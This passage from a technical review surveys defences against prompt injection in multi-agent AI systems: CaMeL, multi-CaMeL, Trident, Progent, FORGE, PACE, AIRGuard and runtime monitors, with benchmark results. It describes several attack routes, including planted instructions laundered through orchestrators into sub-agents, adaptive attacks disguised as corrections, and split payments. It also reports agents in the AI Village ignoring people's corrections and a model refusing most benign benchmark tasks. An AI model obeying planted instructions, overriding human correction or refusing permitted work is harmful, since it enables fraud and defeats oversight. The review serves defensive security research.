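| CaMeL | 9.8% | 0% | None | 8.8% |
| FIDES | 5.1% | 0.1% | None | 3.3% |
| FIDES with approvals | 36.6% | 6.5% | 1.19 | 75.2% |
| Progent | 35.4% | 33.1% | 2.09 | 55.7% |
| Trident | 54.2% | 4.1% | 0.91 | 64.4% |

CaMeL and FIDES without approvals were secure but completed few tasks. Progent, which revises its permissions as tool results arrive, let injected text widen them. FIDES with approvals beat Trident on Sonnet 4.5, mostly on tasks where the content decides which actions to take, but it asked the user for approval about twice per run on those tasks. With only one approval allowed per run, the completion rate on Sonnet 4.5 was 57.3% for Trident and 54.7% for FIDES. The FIDES planner had also read text derived from untrusted data in 90% of its Sonnet runs, after which the user's review was the only check.

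The pattern was similar on the 20 data-dependent tasks from AgentDojo, which matters because a benchmark by a defence's own developers may favour it. Trident completed the task in 53% to 64% of attacked runs, against 14% to 22% for CaMeL and FIDES without approvals. Progent completed it in 50% to 77%, but up to 14% of attacks succeeded when the user approved everything.

The budgets contributed little to these results because the developers set them too high to take effect. The developers later estimated the effect of capping each budget at 32 bits. With GPT-4.1, completion would have fallen from 54.2% to 49.0%, and attack success from 4.1% to 3.1%. With the other three models, completion would have fallen by 8 to 15 percentage points.

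Trident still did badly on the most open-ended work, completing only 22% to 41% of attacked runs on 18 tasks where the content determines which actions to take. The developers read 48 failed runs and found that only one had failed because the planner needed sealed text. In most of the others, a model had chosen the wrong record or tool, misread the content or stopped too early, so stronger models should help. All four models tested were older or smaller than the current frontier models, because the developers wanted attacks that worked against undefended agents.

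Security also increases running costs. A ReplanInject run cost between $0.10 and $0.24. With GPT-4.1, it cost 3.8 times as much as Progent and took 34 seconds on average.

The developers also ran a small multi-agent test, with a coordinator delegating to specialist agents that shared one monitor and one pair of budgets. Attacks succeeded in 1.1% of 90 runs with every approval granted, compared with 36.7% for the same setup without Trident. This setup is closer to the invoice system, but the test was done only once and used one style of attack.

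### What the user has to approve

Trident asked for approval 0.91 to 1.25 times per attacked run. At that rate, a company that handled 200 attack emails a day would face about 180 to 250 requests a day. Narisetty and colleagues warn that such requests tire people out and let attackers target human judgement.

No attack on ReplanInject succeeded when the user reviewed the requests, but this result assumes that the reviewer rejects every request that shows the attacker's call. Only 6% to 9% of the requests in attacked runs showed such a call, so the reviewer would mostly be approving legitimate actions and could easily stop checking them carefully. If the reviewer wrongly approved one in ten of the requests that showed the call, at most 0.6% of attacks would have succeeded.

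The strongest adaptive attack resembled the invoice fraud. It presented the attacker's value as a correction to the action the user had requested, and succeeded in 10% of runs when every approval request was granted. In the invoice case, the approval request would show the payment the clerk expected, to the right supplier, but with a different account number. Few clerks know a supplier's account number by heart, so assuming a perfect reviewer is optimistic here.

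A strict root policy avoids this problem by refusing any account that is not on file. Trident's developers also tried generic root policies, which allowed every read and required a task rule or an approval for every change. Trident performed nearly as well with these as with the strict ones, completing 52.5% of attacked runs with GPT-4.1 and asking for approval an average of 1.07 times per run. But the generic policies had no list of approved accounts, so a payment to a fraudster's account could reach the clerk for approval.

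## Passing tasks and data between agents

CaMeL and FIDES each protect a single agent, but the invoice system has four. A sub-agent receives the orchestrator's message as a user request. If the orchestrator copies text from the supplier's email into that message, nothing shows which words came from the email, and the sub-agent's model treats them as part of its user's request.

### What delegation adds for an attacker

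Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, a paper for a workshop at the ICML machine-learning conference, name three features of multi-agent systems that amplify prompt injection:

- Agents send each other messages, which a filter at the edge of the system never inspects.
- Agents share access to tools, so an attacker who influences a weak agent may get the use of a stronger agent's permissions.
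- Orchestrators trust the reports they receive. For example, a compliance agent might read a tool result with an instruction to approve everything, and the orchestrator would pass on its approval without a second check.

Paul and Nandy tested 14 attack routes on six agents that analyse financial documents, using 50 attack texts per route. They then added four defences: signed messages with a record of their origin, filters between agents, tool permissions fixed by role, and a detector for unusual communication.

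| Where the attack enters | Routes | Success with warnings in prompts only | With signed messages | With all four defences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User's input | 3 | 19% | 19% | 3.8% |
| Tool results and descriptions | 4 | 43% | 43% | 4.6% |
| Messages between agents | 4 | 31% | 2.8% | 1.2% |
| The orchestrator's coordination | 3 | 28% | 18% | 3.4% |

These rates are probably too high for current systems, because all three models tested date from 2024 and Paul and Nandy reported the highest rate among them. The defences may look better than they are, because the attack texts were a fixed set. The paper gives an overall success rate of 4.2% with all four defences, but the rates in the table average about 3.2%.

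Signing messages stops an outsider from forging them, but if a mail agent's report repeats a line that an attacker planted in an email, the agent will still sign the report.

### The confused deputy

In 1988, Norm Hardy described a related problem he called the confused deputy, in which a program uses its permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli et al., 2026) gives an example close to the invoice case. A user asks an orchestrator only to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message asks for a payment, and the orchestrator passes the request to a finance sub-agent without mentioning that its own task was read-only. The sub-agent makes the payment with a valid credential. The payment service can identify the sub-agent but cannot detect that the user never asked for a payment.

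*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem more narrowly. If `R` is the set of permitted pairs of people or agents and resources, a confused deputy attack occurs when:

`(user, resource) ∉ R   and   (agent, resource) ∈ R`

For instance, an employee who is not allowed to see the salary database might ask an agent that has access to it. In the invoice example, the clerk is allowed to make payments but the stranger is not, so this definition would not cover the attack. A check on the user's permissions would not detect it either.

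In *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for Australia's industry department, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) say that agents are especially prone to this mistake because developers generally do not train models to question the authority of whoever prompts them. The attack in May on Grok and Bankrbot appears to fit this pattern.

### Three secure agents in an insecure system

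Peters-Gill and colleagues showed in October that running CaMeL on every agent does not solve the problem. Their system had an orchestrator, a database agent, and a notification agent that could send emails and Slack messages. In each agent, a privileged model wrote a program before seeing any tool results, as CaMeL requires. The researchers used GPT-5.2 throughout and set no security policies.

The user asked for a summary of all job applicants' details to go to Julie on Slack. The researchers had planted an instruction in the database to email the details to an outside address. In simplified form, the orchestrator's program was:

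```python
data    = database_agent("Retrieve all job applicant information.")
summary = quarantined_model("Summarise this.", data)
notification_agent("Send this summary to Julie on Slack: " + summary)
```

The database agent's planner wrote a program with one query, and the agent's interpreter kept the result in a variable. Neither this planner nor the orchestrator's planner saw the data. Each planner's program was the same with and without the attack.

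The last line caused the failure by joining the summary to the instruction. The notification agent's planner treated the combined text as its user's request and wrote a program that sent a Slack message to Julie and an email to the attacker. Each agent followed its own program exactly, but the system took an action the user had not requested.

Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. In the invoice system, an orchestrator could launder the planted line in the same way by forwarding the mail agent's report to the payments agent. The payments agent might then plan a second payment, even though neither agent that handled the email had changed its plan.

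### When single-agent security carries over

Protecting agents individually does stop some attacks. In OMNI-Leak, an earlier attack, text planted in public data makes a database agent query a private database. To do this, the agent would have to change its plan after reading the text, which CaMeL prevents. The attack failed in all five trials. Five trials are few, since an attack with a 45% success rate would still fail five times in a row about 5% of the time, but the result also follows from CaMeL's design.

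Peters-Gill and colleagues proved that control-flow integrity does not carry over in general. They considered systems arranged as a tree, where each sub-agent has one parent and communicates only through calls and replies. They assumed that some user request can make an agent return a tool's result, and that another can make it put one tool's result into a call to the next. Under these assumptions, every system with at least two agents and one source of untrusted data lacks the guarantee. The proof has two cases:

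- If the agent that reads untrusted data has a sub-agent, it can put the data into the sub-agent's instructions.
- If it has a parent, it can return the data to the parent, which can put the data into the agent's next instructions.

The proof shows only that at least one request breaks the guarantee. If no text from a tool enters another agent's instructions, each agent's plan depends only on trusted information, and the whole system stays within a fixed plan.

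### Separate channels for instructions and values

Multi-CaMeL, the researchers' extension of CaMeL, enforces that condition. A call to a sub-agent has two parts, a message that the sub-agent's planner reads and a set of variables whose contents it cannot see. The orchestrator in the invoice example might write:

```python
payments_agent(
    message="Pay Harlow Ltd the given amount to the given account.",
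    variables={"amount": invoice.amount, "account": invoice.account},
)
```

The payments agent's program fetches the variables when it runs. To make the separation reliable, the interpreter requires that the message not depend on any tool output and that each variable keep its record of origin when it moves to another agent.

This restores the guarantee because, if we replace each call to a sub-agent with the program that the sub-agent would write, we get one large program determined by the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can still affect which of the program's branches run.

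As with a single CaMeL agent, stopping a false account number requires a policy on where the number came from. The second rule lets the payments agent apply such a policy. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL without any such policies, so their results concern extra steps in a plan, not false values.

Their software also inherits the first leak that Garby and colleagues found in CaMeL, where a variable keeps a trusted label after a program skips a branch. It avoids the second leak because it does not rerun failed programs.

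### Results on MultiAgentDojo

Peters-Gill and colleagues built MultiAgentDojo by dividing the tools in each AgentDojo setting among two to four sub-agents and adding an orchestrator. For example, they split the banking tools among a transactions agent, a files agent and an account agent. They tested each model on 949 attacked tasks in each of three set-ups. The completion figures come from the 97 user tasks run without attacks.

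| Model | Attack success: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL | Tasks completed: no CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% | 69.1% | 53.6% | 52.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 86.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% | 78.4% | 38.1% | 24.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% | 76.3% | 42.3% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% | 27.8% | 13.4% | 7.2% |
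| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 67.6% | 44.1% | 35.5% |

The demonstrated failure disproves the guarantee despite the 0.2% average, because a guarantee must hold for every request. The average covers only AgentDojo's fixed set of attacks, which were written for single agents. Newer models ignore many of these attacks, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence.

For an attack to succeed with CaMeL on each agent, the planted text also has to enter another agent's instructions, and that agent's planner has to obey it. This happened in about nine of 4,745 runs (0.2%), all of them cases of boundary laundering. An attacker who knew how the agents passed on text could aim for such cases, so the 0.2% rate doesn't estimate the risk from that attacker. The zero attack success rate measured for multi-CaMeL has the same weakness, but the argument about its design supports it.

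The number of completed tasks lost by switching from CaMeL on each agent to multi-CaMeL varies widely between models. Fable 5 lost almost nothing. It had refused 52 of the 97 tasks even without an attack, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark, and it completed 84.4% of the rest under either defence. Peters-Gill and colleagues call the extra loss modest, which is fair for the strongest models, but GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro completed over a third fewer tasks after the switch.

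The extra loss was smaller on AssetOpsBench, a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks. GPT-5.5 completed 87.5% of tasks without CaMeL, 82.1% with CaMeL on each agent and 79.5% with multi-CaMeL. For Fable 5, the figures were 88.4%, 67.0% and 67.9%.

Most failures occurred because a planner could not add a step after seeing the data. In others, a sub-agent could not find what its parent had requested and returned something similar, which the parent's program then used without checking. For example, a mail agent that could not find Harlow's March invoice might return February's, and the parent's program could pay the February invoice again.

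### Permissions that can only shrink

Separate channels protect an agent's plan, and narrow permissions limit the damage if the plan goes wrong. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists overly broad authority as a separate threat because it lets a compromised sub-agent do harm far beyond its task. Several systems therefore use attenuation, where an agent can pass on only part of its authority.

*DelegateGuard* (2026) gives an exact rule. A parent may issue a grant to a child only if:

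```
purpose(child)      is the same as purpose(parent), or narrower
labels(child)       ⊆  labels(parent)
operations(child)   ⊆  operations(parent)
sinks(child)        ⊆  sinks(parent)
depth(child)        <  depth(parent)
```

Labels are the kinds of data the child may use, and sinks are the places it may send output. Depth limits further delegation, and an agent with a depth of zero cannot delegate. The orchestrator could allow the mail agent to read messages from Harlow and report back, but not to send email, and set its depth to zero. A planted instruction to forward the invoice would then fail even if the mail agent tried to obey it.

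Companies often use OAuth, a standard for letting one program act for a user on another service. *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that OAuth's token exchange can record a chain of programs acting for one another but does not compute a narrower permission at each step.

In *AGENTCAP* (2026), each agent signs the token it gives to the next. The checker works back from the last token to the first, verifying each signature and confirming that each token is no broader than its parent and has not been revoked. It repeats the procedure each time because a token that was valid earlier may no longer be valid.

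*Access Control for Agentic AI* (2026) proves that delegation under such a rule cannot increase authority. If `γ₀` is the user's original grant and each later grant is no broader than the one before, then:

`γₙ ≤ γₙ₋₁ ≤ … ≤ γ₁ ≤ γ₀`

The theorem holds only if every step is checked, so it does not cover a payment service that also accepts a shared password. The checks are fast. In a test the paper cites, a system called cA2A took about 0.22 milliseconds per step on 5,400 generated chains. Zhou applies the same principle to certificates, where the limits on an agent's access level, permitted models and call rate can tighten but not loosen down the chain.

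Under attenuation, the orchestrator can delegate only permissions it holds, so its own grant must be awkwardly broad, covering reading mail, changing supplier records and making payments. Any grant to pay Harlow must also limit payment to a specific account, as Trident's templates do.

### Signed approvals and independent checks

A signed approval can be authentic and still be wrong. Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026), in *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, tested this with a supervisor, a researcher, a validator that approves actions and an executor that carries them out. They replaced the validator with a program that forged approvals for 24 unsafe tasks, and without any defence, the executor carried out all 24.

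Safin and colleagues then required a signed, single-use token and a separate check against a written policy. The executor carried out none of the tasks, even though the validator was still compromised. When the attacker had the signing secret, the policy check alone stopped every unsafe task, but the tokens alone stopped none. The researchers' policies classified all 60 test tasks correctly, which a company's policy may not do.

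Safin and colleagues also planted false approvals in a document for the researcher agent to read. These never caused an unsafe action, even without the defence, but they made the validator more likely to refuse legitimate tasks. It refused 49% of them with the token and policy checks on. Adding a model that removed the false approvals cut this to 7%. An attacker could therefore use planted text to delay honest suppliers' payments without stealing money.

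### Credentials and agents that outlive their task

Short-lived credentials limit how long an attacker can use a stolen one, but Surapani and colleagues note that a token's expiry time is a poor guide to when its task ends. A one-hour token for a payment that takes two minutes leaves 58 minutes of unnecessary authority, and a long task may outlast its token. They suggest also limiting the number of uses and revoking the token when the task ends or the user's instructions change. But if the system asks for fresh approval too often, people may grant broad permissions just to stop the requests. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) proposes cancelling every active token in a chain when a monitor detects suspicious behaviour.

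Sub-agents can also keep running after their orchestrator stops. Reid and colleagues recommend passing the shutdown signal to every sub-agent and giving each a time limit in case the signal fails.

New sub-agents may start with too much information as well as too much authority. Cai, Zhang and Hei (*When Child Inherits*, 2026) examined OpenClaw, the personal agent in Zhao and colleagues' attack tests. Its sub-agents could inherit their parent's memory, including any planted instructions, and one sub-agent could shut down another without authority. Cai and colleagues confirmed the flaws with models from five other vendors, which suggests that the harness causes them, not a particular model. They recommend giving each sub-agent only the memory and tools its role requires.

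### How far errors and influence spread

Passing a claim through more agents can make an error harder to find. In *The Hallucination Snowball*, Singh and Pawar (2026) used four agents in sequence to write financial reports and changed 346 figures in the first agent's output. GPT-4o, checking without the source documents, detected 72.0% of the false figures at the first stage but only 50.9% at the last. By then, agents had turned many of them into growth rates and explanations.

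Singh and Pawar then compared running an automatic check once at the end with running the same check after each handover. With no check, 60.7% of the errors survived. The single check at the end reduced this only to 58.4%, while checking after each handover reduced it to 16.2%. The comparison is somewhat biased towards the earlier checks, because they sent corrections to the next agent, whereas the final check could only flag errors. The first check alone caught 75.4% of the errors, and all three together caught 76.9%.

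Influence on a judgement can weaken as it passes along a chain of agents. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains*, Hsu, Ku and Chen (2026) had chains of three agents judge whether Taiwanese officials should lose their posts in recall votes. They showed the first agent ten real social media comments, mostly in favour of recall. On a scale from −1 to +1, the comments moved the first agent's judgement by 0.171, the second's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, a fall of 54% from first to third.

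The two studies probably differ because the later agents in Singh and Pawar's chain did not have the source documents, while each of Hsu and colleagues' agents received the official evidence. An orchestrator that looks up Harlow's account on file has some evidence of its own, but a payments agent that receives only an order has none.

Most of the remaining influence in Hsu and colleagues' chains came through written reasons. When agents passed on only their verdict and confidence, the later agents' average shift fell from 0.097 to 0.021. Restricting a handover to fixed fields may therefore help even when nobody has planted an instruction. Reading the agents' messages would reveal little, because only 4.9% of the first agents' reasons repeated a claim from the comments.

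Results from other systems vary too. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (2025) reports error rates about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of a single agent, with smaller increases in designs that verify work. *From Local Errors to System Failures* (2026) used each agent's own answers to predict how far errors would spread in ten domains. The predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.81 with the measured spread, but the predicted amounts were sometimes far off. A company might use such a method to decide which agent to check first.

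### Peers and other companies' agents

Multi-CaMeL's proof covers only trees of agents. Peters-Gill and colleagues think it could extend to a sub-agent with several parents if each parent's call started with a clean history. Agents that message each other freely or share files are harder to cover, because they may have no common orchestrator and information can flow in cycles. Whether the guarantee can extend to them is an open problem.

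In principle, an attack can spread from one agent to very many others. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes a simulation in which one malicious image, given to one agent, compromised over a million others as agents passed it on. The attacker needed no access to the channels between them. The simulation shows how fast an attack could spread among susceptible agents, but not how fast it would spread among real ones.

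Errors can also spread without an attacker or a message. Reid and colleagues describe a 2025 experiment, the AI Village, in which OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. When o3 asked for the list, a Claude Sonnet agent created an empty file with a suitable name in a shared folder, and other agents took the file as proof that the list existed. Four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it did not exist. A record of who created the file and from what source would have exposed the mistake.

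When agents from different organisations work together, neither organisation can inspect the other's agents or logs, and a company cannot reverse a payment on its own once the money has left. Tracking untrusted data between organisations requires shared infrastructure, which usually does not exist. Reid and colleagues also cite a study of Moltbook, a social platform for AI agents, that found 506 attempted injections in 72 hours, though this figure does not show how many agents obeyed.

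*InterSAGE* (2026) compares several proposals for carrying permissions between organisations, including AIP and HDP. AIP puts an agent's identity, its narrowed permissions and their origin in one chain of tokens. HDP uses signatures to link each step to the person who authorised the task. Surapani and colleagues regard such schemes as early proposals, because tool servers would have to adopt them and agree on what each permission means.

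Companies may also be reluctant to show each other their agents' full tool lists. Zhou offers a version of the certificate that lets an agent prove a particular fact about its permissions without disclosing the rest. Verification takes 13.8 milliseconds.

Even a valid signature from Harlow's own agent would not prove that the new account number is genuine, because a fraudster can take over an agent just as they can take over a mailbox.

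## Checking each tool call against a policy

The payments agent can still use the wrong account even if its permission is narrow and the signature is valid. The company's last chance to stop the payment is after the agent writes the call and before the harness runs it. Ordinary code can then compare the exact supplier, account and amount with rules the company set beforehand.

### Three requirements for a runtime monitor

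The code that makes this comparison is the runtime monitor. Narisetty and colleagues trace its requirements to a 1972 report that J. P. Anderson wrote for the US Air Force:

- Every call must pass through the monitor. If the payments agent can also run its own scripts, it may be able to reach the bank without the monitor.
- The agent must be unable to alter the monitor. No tool should be able to write to the policy or to the monitor's records.
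- The monitor must be small enough for people to verify. This is feasible for a short program that applies rules, but not for a language model.

The first requirement can be hard to meet with existing agents. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) offers a monitor that can run as a proxy, so a user can add it without changing the agent's code. But the proxy cannot check calls to built-in tools that bypass MCP. To cover those, a developer has to add Progent's library to the agent's code.

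The monitor also needs correct information about each tool. Xu, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Single-Use Tokens*, tested a monitor that had allowed no unsafe action in 9,584 test cases. When they falsely marked tools that change things as read-only, the monitor allowed unsafe actions in 97% of the cases. A company should therefore classify its tools itself.

The monitor is still necessary even if tools are reviewed before installation. In *PACE*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe two mail tools with identical code but different written instructions. One tool's instructions tell the model to fill in a fixed template, and the other's tell it to copy a password into the message. They proved that a review that cannot tell two such tools apart cannot justify removing the run-time check from either. A reviewer who noticed the difference in the instructions could still approve one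 and reject the other.

### One payment through the monitor

Suppose the company writes this policy for payments, and the monitor applies the first line that matches:

```
DENY   if the account differs from the one on file for the supplier
DENY   if the account number came from an email or a web page
DENY   if the account on file changed in the last 30 days
       and nobody has confirmed the change by phone
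DENY   if today's payments to the supplier + amount > $10,000
ASK    if amount > $5,000
ALLOW  if the user requested a payment to this supplier
DENY   everything else
```

The payments agent now calls `create_payment` for Harlow Ltd, with the fraudster's account number and an amount of $4,200.

The monitor first normalises the call by putting it into a standard form. Another payment tool might be called `send_funds` and take the amount in cents, but the same rules should apply to both. The monitor in *AIRGuard* (Qin, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), built for agents with many kinds of tools, reduces each call to a type of action, a target, an expected effect and the content that prompted it. Normalising takes work for each tool. Xu and colleagues tested 324 pairs of calls with the same effect but different wording, and rules written for each tool cut the share that the system failed to match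 from 13.9% to 0.9%.

Next, the monitor looks up the agent's permissions. In AIRGuard, a permission records who granted it, to whom, for which actions and targets, and when it expires. An email or web page can never grant one. The clerk's request covers a payment to Harlow but not a change to Harlow's record.

The monitor then checks the arguments. The account number differs from the one on file, so the first line of the policy applies and the monitor denies the call.

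If the numbers had matched, the monitor would have checked the number's label to see where it came from. This check must still work when the number is repeated, because the same number may appear in the email, the mail agent's report and the orchestrator's order. *When Tool Outputs Become Commands* (2026) describes SARA, a monitor in which a value from untrusted text gains no authority when it is repeated. Attacks on SARA succeeded in at most 0.63% of cases in its four main tests. SARA relies on a model for some of its judgements, so the measured rate is not a guarantee.

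Finally, the monitor checks earlier calls, such as recent changes to the record and payments made that day. If no line of the policy denies the call, the monitor either allows it or asks a person. It checks the denials first, as Trident does, so the clerk never sees a payment that the company has ruled out.

When Progent denies a tool call, by default it returns an error message that gives the reason, so the agent can continue with the rest of the task. A rule can instead end the run or refer the call to the user.

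### Harmful series of permitted calls

An attacker can also get a fraudulent payment approved with two calls that each look acceptable. The supplier-records agent changes Harlow's account number, which it has permission to do. The payments agent then pays the account on file. If the database does not keep the label on the new number, a check on the payment alone will find nothing wrong. The 30-day rule catches the fraud because it connects the payment with the earlier change.

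Splitting a payment has a similar effect. Suppose a fraudster has got an account on file as a new supplier and sends three invoices for $4,900, each below the $5,000 limit for asking a person:

| Payment | Total for the day if it runs | Decision without the running total | Decision with the $10,000 cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4,900 | $4,900 | Allow | Allow |
| $4,900 | $9,800 | Allow | Allow |
| $4,900 | $14,700 | Allow | Deny |

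The company still loses $9,800, and the fraudster can try again tomorrow or pose as several suppliers. So the company also needs a monthly cap and a combined cap for all suppliers.

The monitor must check and update the total in a single step. Otherwise, if $4,900 had already gone out and two agents each requested another $4,900 at the same moment, both would read the old total and both payments would run.

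AIRGuard keeps a running record of actions and checks it for known dangerous patterns, such as reading a secret and then sending data over the network, or writing a script and then running it. It can recognise only the patterns its developers foresaw, whereas a spending cap limits an attacker's payments however they were obtained.

A simple list of events can also make unrelated events look connected. If one agent reads a stranger's email and another then makes a payment, the email comes earlier in the list even if it had no influence on the payment. Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, solve this with FORGE, a monitor that records events as a graph, linking each event to the earlier events that may have influenced it, including events in other agents. Before deciding on a call, FORGE waits until the graph contains everything that the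 call depends on.

### Who writes the rules

The company wrote the payment policy above by hand, which is practical for a few dangerous tools. An agent that handles many kinds of request needs rules that vary with the task, and the four systems obtain them differently:

| System | Source of the rules | What the rules can refer to |
|---|---|---|
| Progent | A model, working from the user's request, plus any fixed rules from the company | Tool names and arguments |
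| FORGE | A person, or a model that translates a written policy | Calls, their dependencies, identities and company data |
| PACE | Code that turns the user's request into permissions, plus descriptions of each tool's effects | Effects, data sources, budgets and expiry times |
| AIRGuard | The user's task and the company's policy | Actions, targets, trust in sources and earlier steps |

In Progent, a model writes the first policy before the agent reads any untrusted text. A rule for the invoice might be:

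```
allow create_payment when supplier == "Harlow Ltd" and amount <= 5000
```

Progent gives rules that forbid a call priority over rules that allow it, and blocks any call that no rule covers. As the agent learns more, the model can propose a new policy. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, then looks for a call that the new policy allows and the old one did not. Progent adopts the new policy automatically if there is no such call; otherwise, somebody has to approve the change.

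With GPT-4o, Progent cut the attack success rate on AgentDojo from 39.9% to 1.0%, even though every request for wider permissions was approved in the test. Only 6% of policy updates needed approval. The initial policy alone cut the rate to 2.5%, which suggests that the user's request is enough to identify the tools needed for most AgentDojo tasks. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent cannot stop an attack that stays within the permissions a task needs.

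The rule above allows a payment to any account. If the planted line led the model to change the rule to allow payments only to the fraudster's account, the solver would accept the change, since the old rule already allowed those payments. The solver can prove that permissions have not grown, but it cannot check whether the remaining ones are right.

FORGE's policies use Datalog, a logic language from database research. In the rules below, `:-` means "if" and a comma means "and":

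```
Tainted(e)  :-  UntrustedInput(e).
Tainted(e)  :-  DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)     :-  Payment(a), Tainted(a), not Confirmed(a).
```

Because the email is untrusted, the second rule taints the mail agent's report, then the orchestrator's order, and then the payments agent's call. The last rule blocks the payment unless a person has confirmed it. It would also block payment of a genuine invoice from Harlow, because FORGE treats each message from a model as dependent on everything in that model's history. This is another case of label creep, and confirmation is the exception that lets a legitimate payment through.

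On AgentDojo, adding FORGE to an agent that already repeated the user's request in its prompt cut attack success from 14.1% to 0.9%. Without attacks, task completion fell from 83.7% to 62.5%, and was 33.2% under a stricter information-flow policy. In a test of airline customer service, however, FORGE raised task completion from 74.7% to 81.5% by enforcing the airline's rules on bookings and refunds.

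FORGE guarantees only that the system follows the Datalog rules. If a model translated the rules from a written policy, the model may have left out a condition. Palumbo and colleagues recommend checking that every requirement has a rule and that every rule is based on a requirement.

PACE uses two checks. One looks for a path from untrusted or protected data to an unsafe effect and proposes a way to cut it. The other checks whether the user's request authorises the effect. For the invoice, the path check would propose blocking any payment that used data from the email, and the effect check would then have to determine whether the clerk's request covered the payment. A payment to the fraudster could pass if the permission named Harlow but did not specify the account.

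Agents complete more tasks with both checks than with the path check alone. In a test with Alibaba's Qwen-3.8-27B model, the path check alone stopped every AgentDojo attack but cut task completion from 76.8% to 13.6%. The effect check alone also stopped every attack and left completion at 64.6%, and the full system reached 67.2%. Li and colleagues found that completion fell by at most three percentage points across full benchmarks, but on a subset of AgentDyn tasks it fell by half, from 66.7% to 33.3%. They proved their strongest guarantee for a stricter version of the system than the one they tested. The tested version can restore a call that the path check has blocked.

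### The same policy in the prompt and in code

Qin and colleagues compared enforcing a policy with putting it in the prompt and telling the model to follow it. They tested GPT-5.4-mini on 150 tasks with MCP tools. A hundred of the tasks were malicious, and in half of those the user made the harmful request directly.

| Set-up | Attack success | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
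| AIRGuard's policy in the prompt only | 17% | 86% |
| AIRGuard enforcing the policy | 4% | 75% |

Putting the policy in the prompt stopped five of the 22 successful attacks, and enforcing it stopped 18. The policy was the same in both cases, so the difference is due to enforcement. The loss in utility was only five or six of the 50 harmless tasks, too few for the test to measure it precisely.

AIRGuard helped less on AgentTrap, another benchmark, where it cut the attack success rate with the same model from 13.2% to 8.8%. Eight attacks still succeeded, five of them because AIRGuard did not recognise that the decisive action was dangerous. Code can reliably enforce a decision, but the decision still depends on judging the risk correctly.

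### One adaptive test of Progent

Most of these results come from fixed attacks, against which the twelve defences broken in 2025 had also looked strong. In June 2026, Narisetty and colleagues published an adaptive test of Progent. They targeted its weakest part, the model that updates the policy, by disguising the malicious action as a necessary step the user had already authorised.

The agent used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which also wrote Progent's policies. The researchers tested eight user tasks in each of three AgentDojo settings and repeated the whole test three times. The figures are average attack success rates:

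| Setting | No defence | Progent, standard attack | Progent, adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% |
| Office | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% |

These results are weak evidence about Progent. The office tasks can't show whether it works, because the attacks failed there even without a defence. The adaptive attack was not a severe test either. It did worse overall than the standard one, probably because the disguise meant to get the instruction past the policy model also made the agent less likely to follow it. Narisetty and colleagues tried only one hand-written template, did not optimise it by computer, and did not try attacks confined to actions that the policy already allowed. Their company is also building security tools on the same principle.

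Progent made the agent less useful in this test too. Under the standard attack, task completion fell from 45.2% to 27.1%, and the agent needed about 15 times as many model calls per task. On ReplanInject, fixed attacks succeeded far more often against Progent when the user approved every request.

The search for attacks on PACE was somewhat stronger, with up to 50 attempts at each of 30 attacker goals outside the user's request. Attacks achieved 21 of the goals against an undefended agent and none against PACE. With only 30 goals and one model, the 95% confidence interval for PACE's failure rate extends to 11.4%. The search also left out goals that an attacker could reach with permitted calls.

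### Approving a tool or an exact call

Monitors can differ in what they permit after a person approves an action. In Dongol's analysis, Alice approves a reply to an email, and the monitor then permits the next use of the message-sending tool, whatever the message contains. If a planted instruction takes effect between the approval and the reply, the agent can use the approval to send private data to the attacker. The monitor then blocks Alice's reply because the approval has already been used.

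Approving the exact call is safer, because the monitor then permits a message only if its contents match the approved reply. Dongol still found one small leak. If the private data matches the reply, the injected message goes out a step earlier than planned, and an attacker who can time the messages learns that the data matches the reply.

The clerk should approve one payment to Harlow for the invoice, with the account number, amount and currency fixed. The monitor should compare the tool call with those stored values immediately before the call runs. If an agent changes any of them, the clerk has to approve the payment again.

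### One approval, two payments

Even an exact approval can lead to a duplicate payment. Suppose the clerk approves a $500 transfer and the system issues a single-use token. The bank makes the transfer, but its confirmation gets lost. The agent requests the transfer again, the system issues a new token for the same approval, and the bank pays a second time, even though each token was used only once.

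Xu and colleagues tested how often agents make such repeat requests. They gave three model families 282 high-risk actions with uncertain outcomes, in 10,152 runs. Agents requested an equivalent action again in 39.8% of all runs and in 58% of runs where the confirmation was lost. In a separate test, neither Progent nor AIRGuard stopped a second approval token from being issued and used, because both check whether an action is permitted, and the repeated transfer was permitted.

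CapLease, the system that Xu and colleagues built, prevents this with a permanent ledger. For the $500 transfer it works as follows:

1. The ledger creates one record for the clerk's approval and the exact transfer. A repeat request returns the same record.
2. Before the call runs, the ledger changes the record from "issued" to "prepared" in a single step. If several agents try at once, only one succeeds.
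3. The harness sends the transfer with an idempotency key, a code that is the same for every retry. A bank that supports such keys recognises a repeated code and returns the earlier result instead of paying again.
4. When the bank's receipt arrives, the ledger marks the record as "committed".

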